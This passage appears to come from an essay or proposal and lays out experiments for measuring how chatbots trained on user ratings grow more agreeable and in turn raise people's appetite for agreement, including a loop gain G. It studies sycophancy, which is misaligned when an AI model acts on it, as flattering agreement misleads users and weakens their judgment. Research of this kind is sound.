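- **Ratings to model (a/b).** Train copies of one model on ratings from groups with different appetites for agreement, and compare how agreeable the copies become.
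- **Model to people (c/d).** Randomly assign people to more and less agreeable chatbots for several months. Have them regularly rate a fixed set of answers from elsewhere, until their ratings level off.
- **Recovery (d).** Move everyone to the same chatbot and time how quickly the difference between the groups fades.
- **The whole loop (G).** Give separate populations their own chatbots and retrain each on its users' latest ratings, while control populations keep a chatbot trained only on the first ratings. Once appetite has levelled off after each retraining, G is the latest rise divided by the one before.

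Asking people how much a chatbot has changed them would not be enough. In one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

The estimates would also have to be precise. If G were 0.8, give or take 0.15, people's appetite for agreement could settle anywhere from 3 to 20 times its starting level.
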